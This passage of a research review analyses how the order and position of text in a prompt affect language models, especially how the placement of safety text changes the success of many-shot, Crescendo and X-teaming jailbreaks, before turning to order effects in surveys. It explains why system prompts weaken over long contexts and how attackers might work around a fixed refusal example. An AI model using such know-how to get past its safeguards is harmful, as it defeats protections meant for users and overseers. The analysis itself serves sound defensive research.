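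Causal attention on its own does not obviously favor later examples. The first demonstration can affect the internal state of everything after it, in every layer, while the last can affect only the request and the reply. In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch with and without causal attention, and with and without position encoding, to test what each contributes. They then measured how much the final token's state changed when they slightly altered each part of the input.

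Early tokens had unusually large effects only in the models with causal attention. Without causal attention, late tokens still had large effects with one older type of position encoding, but not with rotary or learned encodings. Pham and colleagues changed one part at a time and retrained, so this is causal evidence about the architecture. However, the models were small and read strings of random words, and the experiments measured sensitivity in general, not refusal.

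They also put the same five demonstrations in all 120 orders and compared the internal states of several language models just before the answer. Prompts that shared a first or last demonstration had similar states, though sharing the first usually had the larger effect. Choosing only the first demonstration by search and filling the other places at random worked about as well as searching over every order. With Qwen-2.5-14B, accuracy averaged 89.6% over six tasks when only the first demonstration was searched, 88.3% with the full search and 85.0% with no search.

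This doesn't necessarily conflict with recency, because the two measurements are different. Two prompts that share an opening can have similar internal states even if the opening doesn't push the answer toward its own label. Five short demonstrations are also very different from 64 long ones.

Attention to the start of a prompt is even less informative about primacy, because a large weight on the first token doesn't show that the model relies on the first demonstration. In the early layers of Qwen-2.5-72B, Pham and colleagues found that the final token gave 80% to 90% of its attention to the first token. Transformers commonly have such an *attention sink*. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. Gao and Gao tested this in Qwen3-4B, where the first token is the first word of the prompt. Erasing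 that word's contribution in the layers that look up labels hurt performance when no label in the prompt repeated, which made copying a label unlikely to help. It had no measurable effect when labels did repeat.

### A recency bias and the heads that offset it

Gao and Gao traced how the correct label gets from the demonstrations to the answer in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts attach invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" to short sentences and end with an unlabeled sentence. Attention heads in the middle layers store the type of each sentence at the label that follows it. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the new sentence with these stored types and copy the labels that match.

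The readers give more weight to recent labels. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats (natural-log units) from the first label to the last. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so the last label gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first (e^0.5 to e^0.85), other things being equal.

Two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push the model away from whichever label came last. When Gao and Gao replaced the output of these heads with its average over many prompts, the model preferred the most recent label. Its margin, the log-odds of the right label over the wrong one, also rose by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 when 24 random heads were treated the same way. This is causal evidence because disabling the brakes changed the model's behavior, and disabling the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect.

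With the brakes working, shuffling the twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged because shifts in opposite directions canceled out. On half of the prompts, the margin moved by more than a nat. A one-nat increase raises a 50% chance of the right label to 73%. A test that reports only the average over prompts could therefore find no order effect in a model whose individual answers depend heavily on order.

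This experiment did not involve refusal, and most of it used base models, which have had no training as assistants. Nobody has looked for brakes in the refusals of Gemma or GPT-OSS-20B, so the natural guess that Gemma's are weak and GPT-OSS-20B's are strong is untested. It is also unclear what training would strengthen them. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations to do so, but the brakes ended up no stronger than in a version fine-tuned on short prompts. In both versions, disabling the readers did about three times as much damage as before fine-tuning.

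### Can a small tilt produce a 35-point gap?

Giving the last example twice the weight of the first is a mild preference compared with the running average's ratio of 760 to 1. Suppose the weights in the refusal study rise by a constant ratio from each of the 64 demonstrations to the next, and the last has 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. The harmful half would then have 56% to 61% of the total weight when it comes last and 39% to 44% when it comes first.

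For Gemma, this modest change would have to produce a gap of 35 points. An S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so the smallest change in the log-odds of compliance that could produce this gap is 1.46 nats, which moves compliance from 32.5% to 67.5%. At that rate, raising the harmful share of the weight from 0 to 100% would change the log-odds by 7 to 12 nats, multiplying the odds by somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000. The model would therefore need a steep threshold, nearly always refusing on one side and nearly always complying on the other.

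Gemma's other results rule out even this explanation. Under the same mild tilt, 16 harmful demonstrations at the end have 0.30 to 0.34 of the weight, which is less than 32 at the front have, so compliance should be higher with the 32 at the front, however steep the threshold. But Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when 16 harmful demonstrations came last, and presumably with at most about 33% when 32 came first. That upper bound assumes that the rate with 32 last, which was 35 points higher than with 32 first, was between the 51.1% for 16 last and the 68.3% for 48 last.

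If weights rise at a constant ratio from one demonstration to the next, the last demonstration must have more than three times the weight of the first for the final 16 to outweigh the 32 before them. Either the tilt toward later demonstrations in Gemma is larger than the one Gao and Gao measured, or something besides reader attention contributes to the effect.

A larger tilt is plausible because the prompts are longer. If the 0.5 to 0.85 nats build up evenly over twelve labels, each step adds 0.05 to 0.08 nats. Over 64 demonstrations, the same steps would add up to 2.9 to 4.9 nats, giving the last demonstration 18 to 130 times the weight of the first. The attention account would then describe the same weighting as a running average with parameter a between about 0.04 and 0.07, which puts 81% to 92% of the weight on the harmful half when that half comes last.

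This extrapolation is speculative. When Gao and Gao used a formula fitted to twelve demonstrations to predict attention with eighteen, it overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of the heads. They found that each head gives a nearly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, so each label receives less as more are added. Opposing mechanisms could also offset part of the extra weight on later examples.

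### The prompt as a kind of fine-tuning

Another account compares reading a prompt to being trained on it. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes a model's weights in small steps that each reduce the error on some examples. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt is in one respect equivalent to a change in weights.

Each layer of a transformer passes the output of its attention step through a matrix of weights, W. Write A(C, x) for the attention output at token x when context C precedes it, and A(x) for the output without the context. The model would compute the same result with the context removed if W changed by

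ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W · (A(C, x) − A(x)), which is what the context added. In a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves models trained on language to future work.

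The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that the model learns by gradient descent. If the context arrives one token at a time, ΔW grows in steps. Dherin and colleagues write these steps in the form of gradient descent, but they point out that *any* series of additions can be written this way. The step-by-step description also doesn't imply that later examples weigh more, because the steps add up to a total that depends only on the final attention output. The required change in weights also differs from one token to the next, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all tokens.

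In one special case, a simplified form of attention with specially chosen weights, the context has the same effect as one step of gradient descent on all the examples at once, so their order makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to many-shot jailbreaks, attacks that fill the prompt with harmful demonstrations. They argue that N such demonstrations act like fine-tuning on N harmful examples. Let Z(x) be the model's internal state for the request x, L_i the error on demonstration i, and η the size of the training step. Their approximation for the change in the state is

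ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇L_i,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. This is a first-order approximation, accurate when the steps are small.

The formula cannot explain the order effect, because a sum is the same in any order. As written, it also does not explain why more demonstrations strengthen the attack, because it divides the sum by N. Doubling the number of similar demonstrations leaves the change the same size unless η also grows.

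Order appears only in the terms that the approximation leaves out. Consider training on example 1 and then on example 2. The second step starts from weights that the first has already altered, so its gradient is slightly different. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients at the starting weights, and H₁ and H₂ the matrices that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move, then

weights after 1, then 2 ≈ start − η(g₁ + g₂) + η² H₂g₁.

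In the opposite order, the last term is η² H₁g₂. The order effect is the difference between these two terms, so it scales with the square of the step size.

The simplest case is the running average, which is gradient descent on the squared error ½(x_t − m)² with step size a. Swapping two neighboring examples at the end changes the estimate by a²(x₂ − x₁). With a = 0.1, swapping one harmful and one benign example changes it by only 0.01. These differences add up over a long prompt, so moving all 32 harmful demonstrations from the front to the end changes the estimate by 0.93.

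Implicit fine-tuning could in principle produce a strong recency effect, but only if the model's internal changes behaved like successive, fairly large steps. The evidence that they do is limited. Dherin and colleagues found that real fine-tuning and the changes implied by the prompt were closely aligned and reduced error in similar ways, but only on the straight-line task. Gao and Gao found that language models sorting labeled sentences used a lookup, with no step resembling a gradient update.

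Chen and colleagues' own evidence is that the model's internal state drifts as the number of harmful demonstrations grows. They plotted the state at the last token of a harmful request in two dimensions chosen to separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones. With one harmful demonstration before the request, the state lay among the harmful requests. With 2, 4 and 8, it moved steadily toward the harmless ones, and with 16 it was among them. They saw this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

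The drift fits the fine-tuning account, but it would fit almost any account in which harmful demonstrations gradually make the request look more acceptable. The evidence is also correlational. Chen and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and saw both the state and the refusals change, but they did not push the state back to see whether refusal returned. Such a test is possible in principle, since Dai and Patel cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who suppressed refusal by removing a single direction from models' internal states. To explain recency, an experimenter would also need to compare the drift for the same demonstrations in different orders.

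### What text after the request can change

The fine-tuning account runs into a further problem when Chen and colleagues use it to explain their defense, which places a refusing example after the request. They write the total change in the request's internal state as the sum of two parts:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x).

The first part comes from the attacker's demonstrations and the second from the refusing example, which supposedly moves the request's state back to where the model would refuse.

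Under causal attention, the second part is exactly zero at every token of the request. Before the first layer, a token's state depends only on the token and its position. Each layer then computes the token's new state only from its own state and those of earlier tokens, so adding text later in the prompt does not change the token's state at any layer.

The defense can still work, but the refusing example can only affect its own tokens and those after them. These include the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins its reply. There the model can draw on the attacker's demonstrations, the request in its drifted state and the refusing example. A recency effect in attention would favor the refusing example because it is the nearest of the three. To check whether the refusing example reverses the drift, researchers would have to measure the state where the reply begins, with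 and without the example.

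## Where the safety text sits relative to the request

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a refusing example worked best when placed after the request, even though it cannot change how the model has already processed that request. Their defense, SafeEnd, appends the same exchange to every prompt, regardless of the attack, the model or the subject of the request. In the exchange, a user asks how to get around system security checks, and the assistant declines in two brief sentences.

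### One refusing example in three positions

Chen and colleagues compared safety text at the start, middle and end positions on Llama-3.1-8B. They took harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested two attacks. One used a many-shot context of harmful demonstrations, and the other, Crescendo, starts with innocuous questions and escalates over several turns. They used the classifier LlamaGuard-3 to judge the replies. The table gives attack success rates.

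| Position of the example | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| End, after the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Placing the example at the start lowered attack success by less than 6 points in every column. Moving it to the middle lowered attack success by another 15 to 18 points, and moving it to the end eliminated nearly all of what remained.

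On two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chen and colleagues compared the end position with no defense and with the In-Context Defense, for which they used ten refusing examples. These are the HarmBench results, with Llama's for comparison:

| Model | Attack | No defense | Ten refusing examples | One example after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Many-shot | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
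| GPT-4o | Many-shot | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Many-shot | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Crescendo | 77.0% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Crescendo | 46.0% | 44.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crescendo | 57.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |

The many-shot attack was already weak against the commercial models, so SafeEnd could lower its success rate by only about 6 points. The conversational attacks were much stronger. X-teaming, in which several cooperating AI agents plan and adapt the conversation, succeeded against GPT-4o 89.3% of the time without a defense and never with SafeEnd.

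The comparison with ten examples changes both the number of examples and their position. Wei and colleagues, who devised the In-Context Defense, put their refusing examples before the user's request. If Chen and colleagues did the same, ten early examples (55.0%) protected Llama only slightly better than one early example (58.0%), and SafeEnd's advantage comes from its position. A fairer test would also put the ten examples after the request.

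SafeEnd caused little over-refusal. Llama's rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on XSTest and from 8.0% to 8.4% on OKTest. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on XSTest and doubled on OKTest, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

### What the end position combines

The example at the end comes both last and after the request. Chen and colleagues didn't test it just before the request, after all of the attacker's demonstrations, so their results can't separate a recency effect from an effect of following the request.

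Recency explains at least part of the difference between positions. The safety example comes before the request in both the start and middle positions, so the 15- to 18-point gain between them must come from where the example sits among the demonstrations.

A rough calculation suggests that recency could account for the rest as well. In the many-shot test on HarmBench, the example lowered the log-odds of attack success by 0.23 at the start, 0.86 in the middle and 3.68 at the end. Suppose the effect shrinks by a constant factor with each attacker demonstration that follows the example:

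effect = c · (1 − a)^k,

where k is the number of later demonstrations, c is the effect when there are none, and a is the rate of forgetting. This is how an example's weight fades in a running average. With 32 demonstrations, k is 32, 16 and 0 in the three positions. Setting c to 3.7 and a to 0.08 gives effects of about 0.26, 0.97 and 3.7, close to those observed. On AdvBench, the same rate of forgetting fits about equally well with c = 4.1.

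A formula with two adjustable numbers will often fit three results, so the fit is weak evidence for it. But the formula does make a prediction about the missing condition, where the example comes just before the request. If only recency matters, attack success should stay around 4%, as it does when the example comes at the end. If coming after the request matters in itself, the rate should be clearly higher.

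In the self-reminder study, a written reminder placed only after the request protected ChatGPT less than one placed only before it, so putting safety text after the request is not always more effective. But an example may work differently from a reminder, which states a rule. SafeEnd's example shows a refusal right before the model replies, and the model could simply imitate it.

Distraction by the appended exchange is unlikely to explain the failed attacks in general. If the model answered the example's question or continued from its refusal, the judge would find nothing harmful and count the attack as a failure. But with the example appended, Llama scored 77.8% on GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 78.1% without it, so it was still answering the question that came before the example.

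The baselines also need care because Llama's undefended rates conflict, as do the Qwen rates noted earlier. Chen and colleagues' main results give 63.5% for Llama with 32 harmful demonstrations, but their test of longer contexts gives the same figure as Llama's peak, reached with 64 demonstrations. They also report the defended rates, 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen, both as results for 32 demonstrations and as upper limits across all lengths. Perhaps the main results are each model's worst case, mislabeled as results for 32 demonstrations.

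This matters most for the start position. If the 58.0% came from prompts with 32 demonstrations and the 63.5% from prompts with 64, the early example may have had even less effect than it seems, or none. The forgetting rate calculated above would also change, to about 0.04 if all the prompts had 64 demonstrations. The discrepancy is too small to explain the drop to around 4%. Chen and colleagues also report that SafeEnd kept attack success at or below about 4% in four models as the number of demonstrations rose from 32 to 256.

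The results for conversational attacks are harder to assess. SafeEnd cut the success rates of Crescendo and X-teaming from as high as 100% to 0.0% on all four models and both collections. All of these rates rely on an automated judge, and Chen and colleagues leave tests against more adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knew about the fixed example could prepare the model to disregard it. The defense also requires the developer to control the end of the prompt.

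### A block of demonstrations before and after the question

Cobbina and Zhou (2025) made the comparison missing from the SafeEnd study, but for ordinary tasks. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, they moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations among four positions: the start and end of the system prompt, and the start and end of the user's message, immediately before and after the question. They tested ten open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks.

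The clearest results come from MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on many subjects.

| Position of the demonstrations | Mean accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user's message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou describe their findings as a primacy bias. On this test, however, accuracy was nearly the same for the three positions before the question, with no statistically significant differences among them. It fell only when the demonstrations came after the question. Whether text comes before or after the question can therefore matter separately from how early it appears.

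The loss is about 24 points based on the averages and 18 to 21 points in Cobbina and Zhou's pairwise tests. Some of it probably comes from models failing to answer in the required format. With the demonstrations after the question, Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model scored 5% and Mistral's 8×7B model scored 12%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Without these two models, the average loss is about 13 points. The low score with no demonstrations also suggests formatting failures, since models that reach 69% with five examples must already know many of the answers.

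The share of changed answers was often larger than the change in accuracy, because some answers became right as others became wrong. When Cobbina and Zhou moved the block from its usual place at the start of the user's message, up to 45.5% of the smallest Qwen model's predictions changed on a news-sorting task. On GSM8K, more than 90% of answers changed in nearly every model and position. For free-text answers, though, they counted any shift of more than 0.05 in a text-overlap score as a change, so a difference in wording alone could count.

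Larger models were generally more stable, but size didn't reliably predict how stable a particular model was. On MMLU, moving the demonstrations from just before the question to just after it lowered the scores of the Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by 34, 1 and 4 points, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 28 points, while the 72-billion-parameter one gained 1. On GSM8K, however, the same move raised the largest Llama model's score from about 12 to 42 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer.

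These results are compatible with SafeEnd's. A demonstration of how to solve a problem is useful only if the model applies it to the question, and under causal attention the model cannot do this while processing a question that comes before the demonstration. A refusal depends much less on the details of the request, because the same sentence can answer nearly any harmful question. An example of a refusal can therefore be effective even if it comes too late to affect how the model processes the request.

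The amount of text after the request may also matter. SafeEnd's single short example lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by only 0.2 points, while Cobbina and Zhou's block of five examples lowered the MMLU score of a Qwen model of the same size by 28 points. The two studies used different tests and formats, but developers can't assume that a longer set of safety examples after the request would leave ordinary answers unaffected.

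### Distance between the system prompt and the request

All the safety text in the SafeEnd tests was fairly close to the request. With the defense added, the GPT-4o prompts averaged 2,649 tokens, far fewer than in a long conversation or agent task.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested the effect of distance by varying only the neutral text between the system prompt and a fixed attack. Their main model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. They compared two safety system prompts. The short one told the model in three sentences to refuse harmful requests and help fully with legitimate ones. The long one, at about 7,700 tokens, was an abridged version of Anthropic's published constitution, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have.

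Lowet and Kurzeja also tested two kinds of defense that work inside the model. *Refusal steering* adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state at every token. The vector is the average difference between the states produced by harmful and harmless requests. A *constitutional adapter* is a small set of trained parameters that changes the model's computation at every token. To make it, they trained one set of parameters on stories and advice that followed the constitution and another on similar documents about careful work, without ethical content, then subtracted the second set from the first to remove effects of style and format. Neither group of documents contained jailbreaks.

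In short contexts, the system prompts did about as well as refusal steering. The first column of figures below averages four single-message attacks. The second covers only the attack later used with filler text. That attack consists of two fixed jailbreak templates.

| Defense | Attack success, four attacks | Attack success, templates only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 56% |
| Short safety prompt | 13% | 36% |
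| Long constitution prompt | 12% | 13% |
| Refusal steering | 11% | 22% |
| Constitutional adapter (low-rank version) | 4% | 1% |

These rates are derived from the reductions Lowet and Kurzeja report relative to the undefended model. The low-rank version of the adapter changes the model's weights slightly. A second version, which adds vectors of varying strength to the model's internal state, did about as well as the prompts on average, but its results varied widely between training runs.

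For the distance test, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 history of the horse before the attack, keeping any system prompt at the front. As the filler grew, the system prompts protected less, and eventually the model did worse with them than with the same filler and no system prompt. They plot this decline but don't tabulate it. Refusal steering and the adapters kept working at every length.

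The undefended model also changed as filler was added, though not steadily:

| Filler before the attack (tokens) | Attack success without a defense |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% |
| 8,192 | 47.5% |
| 16,384 | 49.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.1% |
| 65,536 | 64.1% |

A moderate amount of filler made the attack less successful, and only the longest filler made it clearly more successful. Without an undefended comparison, a researcher who measured safety with a system prompt at two context lengths could mistake such changes for a change in how well the prompt works. The result rests on one attack, because the undefended rate for the other three changed so much with filler that Lowet and Kurzeja left them out.

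Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the decline in the system prompt's protection to attention. Earlier work had found that models attend less to the system prompt as a dialogue gets longer. If a system prompt protects the model mainly through attention to its tokens, putting more text between it and the request should weaken the protection, while a change applied at every token should be unaffected. The results broadly fit this explanation, but Lowet and Kurzeja report no measurements of attention.

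Fading attention also doesn't explain the most surprising result, that adding a system prompt can make the model less safe. A model that ignores the prompt completely should be as safe as it would be without one, so something other than fading attention must be causing the harm.

The model may keep following only part of the prompt. Both prompts encourage helpfulness as well as refusal. The short one ends by asking for full, direct help with legitimate requests, and the long one lists many ways of being overcautious. If the instruction to refuse lost its influence sooner than the encouragement to help, the prompt would on balance favor the attacker. This is untested, but researchers could check it by repeating the experiment with prompts that contain only the instruction to refuse.

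The model's design may also contribute. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-4B use linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a fixed-size running summary instead of keeping every token available. Early instructions could fade from this summary even if the remaining layers still attended to them. A padding test on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses ordinary attention throughout, would help separate the two causes.

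Refusal steering still worked after 65,536 tokens of filler, so the long context had not disabled the model's ability to refuse. But steering acts directly on the tokens where the reply begins, so it differs from a system prompt in more than distance. A cleaner test would keep the total length fixed and move the system prompt's text to just after the filler. This would show whether protection failed because the system prompt was too far from the request or because the context was too long.

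Multi-turn attacks also put more text between the system prompt and the final request. Crescendo succeeded against the undefended Qwen3.5-4B 99.2% of the time, and the short and long prompts lowered this by only 3.2 and 0.6 points. The low-rank adapter lowered it by 16 to 34 points, depending on the training run. SafeEnd, which puts its safety text at the end of the prompt, reportedly stopped Crescendo altogether. This is consistent with safety text working better when it comes late, but the two studies used different models, attackers and judges, and a Crescendo conversation changes in content as well as length.

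The adapters were stable, but they raised refusals of harmless requests by roughly 10 to 18 points, and the low-rank version cut the pass rate on a coding test from about 46% to 25%. The system prompts lowered the pass rate on the same test by about a point.

### Examples between the rule and the request

Much less text can weaken a safety rule if the text consists of examples. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested two safety system prompts of about 25 words each. A *role prompt* told the model it was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, and a *task prompt* told it that its task was to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both also told it to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested each prompt alone, with three harmless question-and-answer examples, and with three examples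 of refusal.

They combined the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench with six types of jailbreak and measured the safe rate, the share of replies that a judge model classified as safe. Both prompts worked well alone. For Qwen3-8B, for example, the safe rate rose from 75.6% with no defense to 98.8% with the role prompt and 93.1% with the task prompt. The table shows how many percentage points the safe rate changed when they added examples.

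| Model | Role prompt, harmless examples | Role prompt, refusing examples | Task prompt, harmless examples | Task prompt, refusing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
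| Mean of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Mean without reasoning mode | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts, by up to 4.5 points, and weaken task prompts, by up to 21.2. Their headline averages slightly overstate the contrast because only the task-prompt averages include the reasoning mode. When the same models are compared, examples still weaken task prompts but strengthen role prompts only slightly or not at all. Role prompts also had less room to improve, since their safe rates were already between 90.8% and 98.8%.

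The contrast shrinks further across all four of the study's test sets. On average, harmless examples lowered the safe rate by 0.6 points with role prompts and 3.0 with task prompts, while refusing examples lowered it by 0.9 and 4.0. The standard deviations ranged from 3.1 to 7.6 points and were larger than the average change in every case. Not every model followed the pattern. On HarmBench, adding examples to the task prompt lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's safe rate from 94.9% to 80.7% but raised Qwen3-8B's from 84.8% to 93.2%.

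Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce the role described in a role prompt, while they draw attention away from the instructions in a task prompt. For the second effect, they argue that the share of attention on the instructions falls roughly in proportion to

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F),

where L₀ is the length of the instructions and L_F the length of the examples. But both prompts occupy the same place, with the examples after them and the request last. They are also about equally long, so the formula predicts nearly the same loss of attention for both. Position and length alone therefore cannot explain why one prompt suffered more than the other.

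The wording must matter in some way, but the study had only one prompt of each type, so the difference could come from describing a role instead of a task or from some other detail of the two texts. Wang and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses and did not measure attention. They also kept the order fixed. An experimenter would have to put the same examples both before and after the rule, with several wordings of each prompt, to learn whether position contributes at all.

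## What survey research shows about order effects, and how far it carries over

Survey researchers have measured order effects in people since at least the 1940s. Their standard method is the split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get the same material in different orders. Any difference between the halves too large to be chance must come from the order. These experiments have produced explanations precise enough to be proved wrong, and some make predictions that researchers could test on prompts, though the experiments themselves can't show what happens inside a language model.

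The research covers three order effects. A *response-order effect* occurs when the order of the answer options within a question changes how people answer it. A *question-order effect* occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. An *evidence-order effect* occurs when the order of facts or arguments changes the conclusion people draw from them.

### The order of answer options

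If an interviewer asks whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem, a few people will pick whichever they heard last. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 548 experiments of this kind from Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. About half of the respondents heard a question's two options in one order, and the rest heard them in reverse. The average experiment had 853 respondents.

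On average, people chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when it came last. This recency effect was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments. A primacy effect was significant in only 1.8%, no more than chance would produce. Order made no significant difference in the remaining 79%.

The usual explanation is *satisficing theory*. To answer a question well, a person has to interpret it, search memory, combine what comes to mind into a judgment, and express that judgment as one of the options. People who satisfice take less care with these steps. They look mainly for reasons to accept the option they are considering, and they stop when an option seems good enough. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the previous one. People can consider only the last option without interruption, which gives it an advantage.

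When people read a list of options, they have time to think about the first one, so by the time they reach the later ones they already have reasons to choose an earlier one. The theory therefore predicts primacy when people read the options and recency when they hear them. The 1984 General Social Survey, a US national survey, found primacy with a printed list of 13 qualities in a child. When honesty was third on the list, 65.7% of respondents named it among the three most desirable qualities, compared with 48.4% when the list was reversed.

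Satisficing should be more common when a question is hard or the respondent is less able to answer it. Holbrook and colleagues found an average recency effect of 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those with some college education. The effect was also larger when questions were harder to understand and when the options were full sentences instead of single words. It grew by about 0.03 points for each question already asked, which adds up to roughly 2 points by the end of the longest surveys.

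Question wording also affected recency. Some questions sound complete before the interviewer reads the options, such as one that asks how people feel about a president and then offers two descriptions. These produced 1.54 points less recency than questions that told people to wait for the options. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people begin to answer the complete-sounding questions during the interviewer's pause. In recordings of 71 interviews, the pause averaged 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds between the options of another type of question. That difference is only marginally significant, so it weakly supports the explanation.

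### Fairness between two sides

Earlier questions can affect answers much more than the order of options does. In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist news reporters. The share was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

The usual explanation is the *norm of evenhandedness*, the idea that rivals should have the same rights. A respondent who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters will find it hard to refuse Russian reporters the same access. A respondent who gets the question about Russian reporters first may not think of the comparison.

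In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation with a similar pair of questions about whether labor unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. In the original 1947 American poll, support for business spending rose from 13% to 24% when the question about unions came first, and support for union spending fell from 23% to 16% when the question about businesses came first. Stark and colleagues repeated this experiment and another between 2013 and 2015, with 25,640 respondents in 12 countries.

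They argued that evenhandedness can change answers only if people favor one side to begin with. Someone who treats unions and businesses alike has nothing to correct. The effect should therefore appear in some countries but not others.

| Samples | Side with more support when asked about first | Effect of asking about the other side first |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Netherlands, United Kingdom | Unions | Support for businesses rose by about 4 to 6 points |
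| Denmark, Taiwan | Businesses | Support for unions rose by about 5 points |
| Iceland | Businesses | Support for unions did not change, and support for businesses rose by 4 points |
| Germany (two samples), Norway, Sweden | Neither | No significant change |

Ten of the eleven samples fit the prediction. The exception is Iceland, where the side people already favored gained support. The original pattern, in which the favored side also loses support, appeared only in the United States and Canada.

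The second failed prediction was that question order would affect more educated people less, because they would think of fairness without a reminder. Of 44 tests for such a difference, only two were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Education therefore seems to do little to reduce the effect of an earlier question, although it does reduce the effect of option order.

Stark and colleagues also discuss a project that repeated the reporters experiment in 36 samples in 2014. The effect was significant in only 36% of them, although it was clear when the samples were combined. Twenty-eight had fewer than 150 people, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably.

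### Subtraction or contrast

The other experiment that Stark and colleagues repeated concerns abortion. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans said a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion, but only 48.1% said so when they had first answered a question about abortion in the case of a likely serious birth defect. Question order barely changed support for abortion in the case of a birth defect, which was 84.0% when that question came first and 83.0% when it came second.

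There are two explanations. According to the *subtraction* account, people assume that an interviewer won't ask the same thing twice. After the question about birth defects, they take the next one to be about a woman whose reasons don't include a birth defect, so they find her case weaker. According to the *perceptual contrast* account, people understand the question the same way in either order, but the woman's reason seems less compelling after a stronger one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

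Both accounts require people to see a birth defect as the better reason. People did in 11 of the 14 samples, and in ten of those, support for the married woman fell when her question came second. The fall was only marginally significant in one of the two American samples. The exception was Japan, where people saw a birth defect as the much better reason but the order of the questions made no difference.

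Neither account predicts an order effect in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people supported abortion equally in both cases. Yet support for abortion in the married woman's case fell there by 3 to 11 points. Across all the samples, the gap in support between the two cases was almost unrelated to the size of the order effect.

The contrast explanation can perhaps still be defended. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, a Dane who finds one reason good and the other excellent says yes to both, so a difference that a rating scale would reveal stays hidden. The subtraction explanation is harder to defend. Reinterpreting a question takes some mental effort, so if subtraction were the cause, more educated people should show a larger effect. No such pattern appeared in the separate countries, and when Stark and colleagues pooled them, the effect was slightly smaller among the more educated.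 In an earlier study, researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, and none of them mentioned birth defects.

### Four patterns, and what survives them

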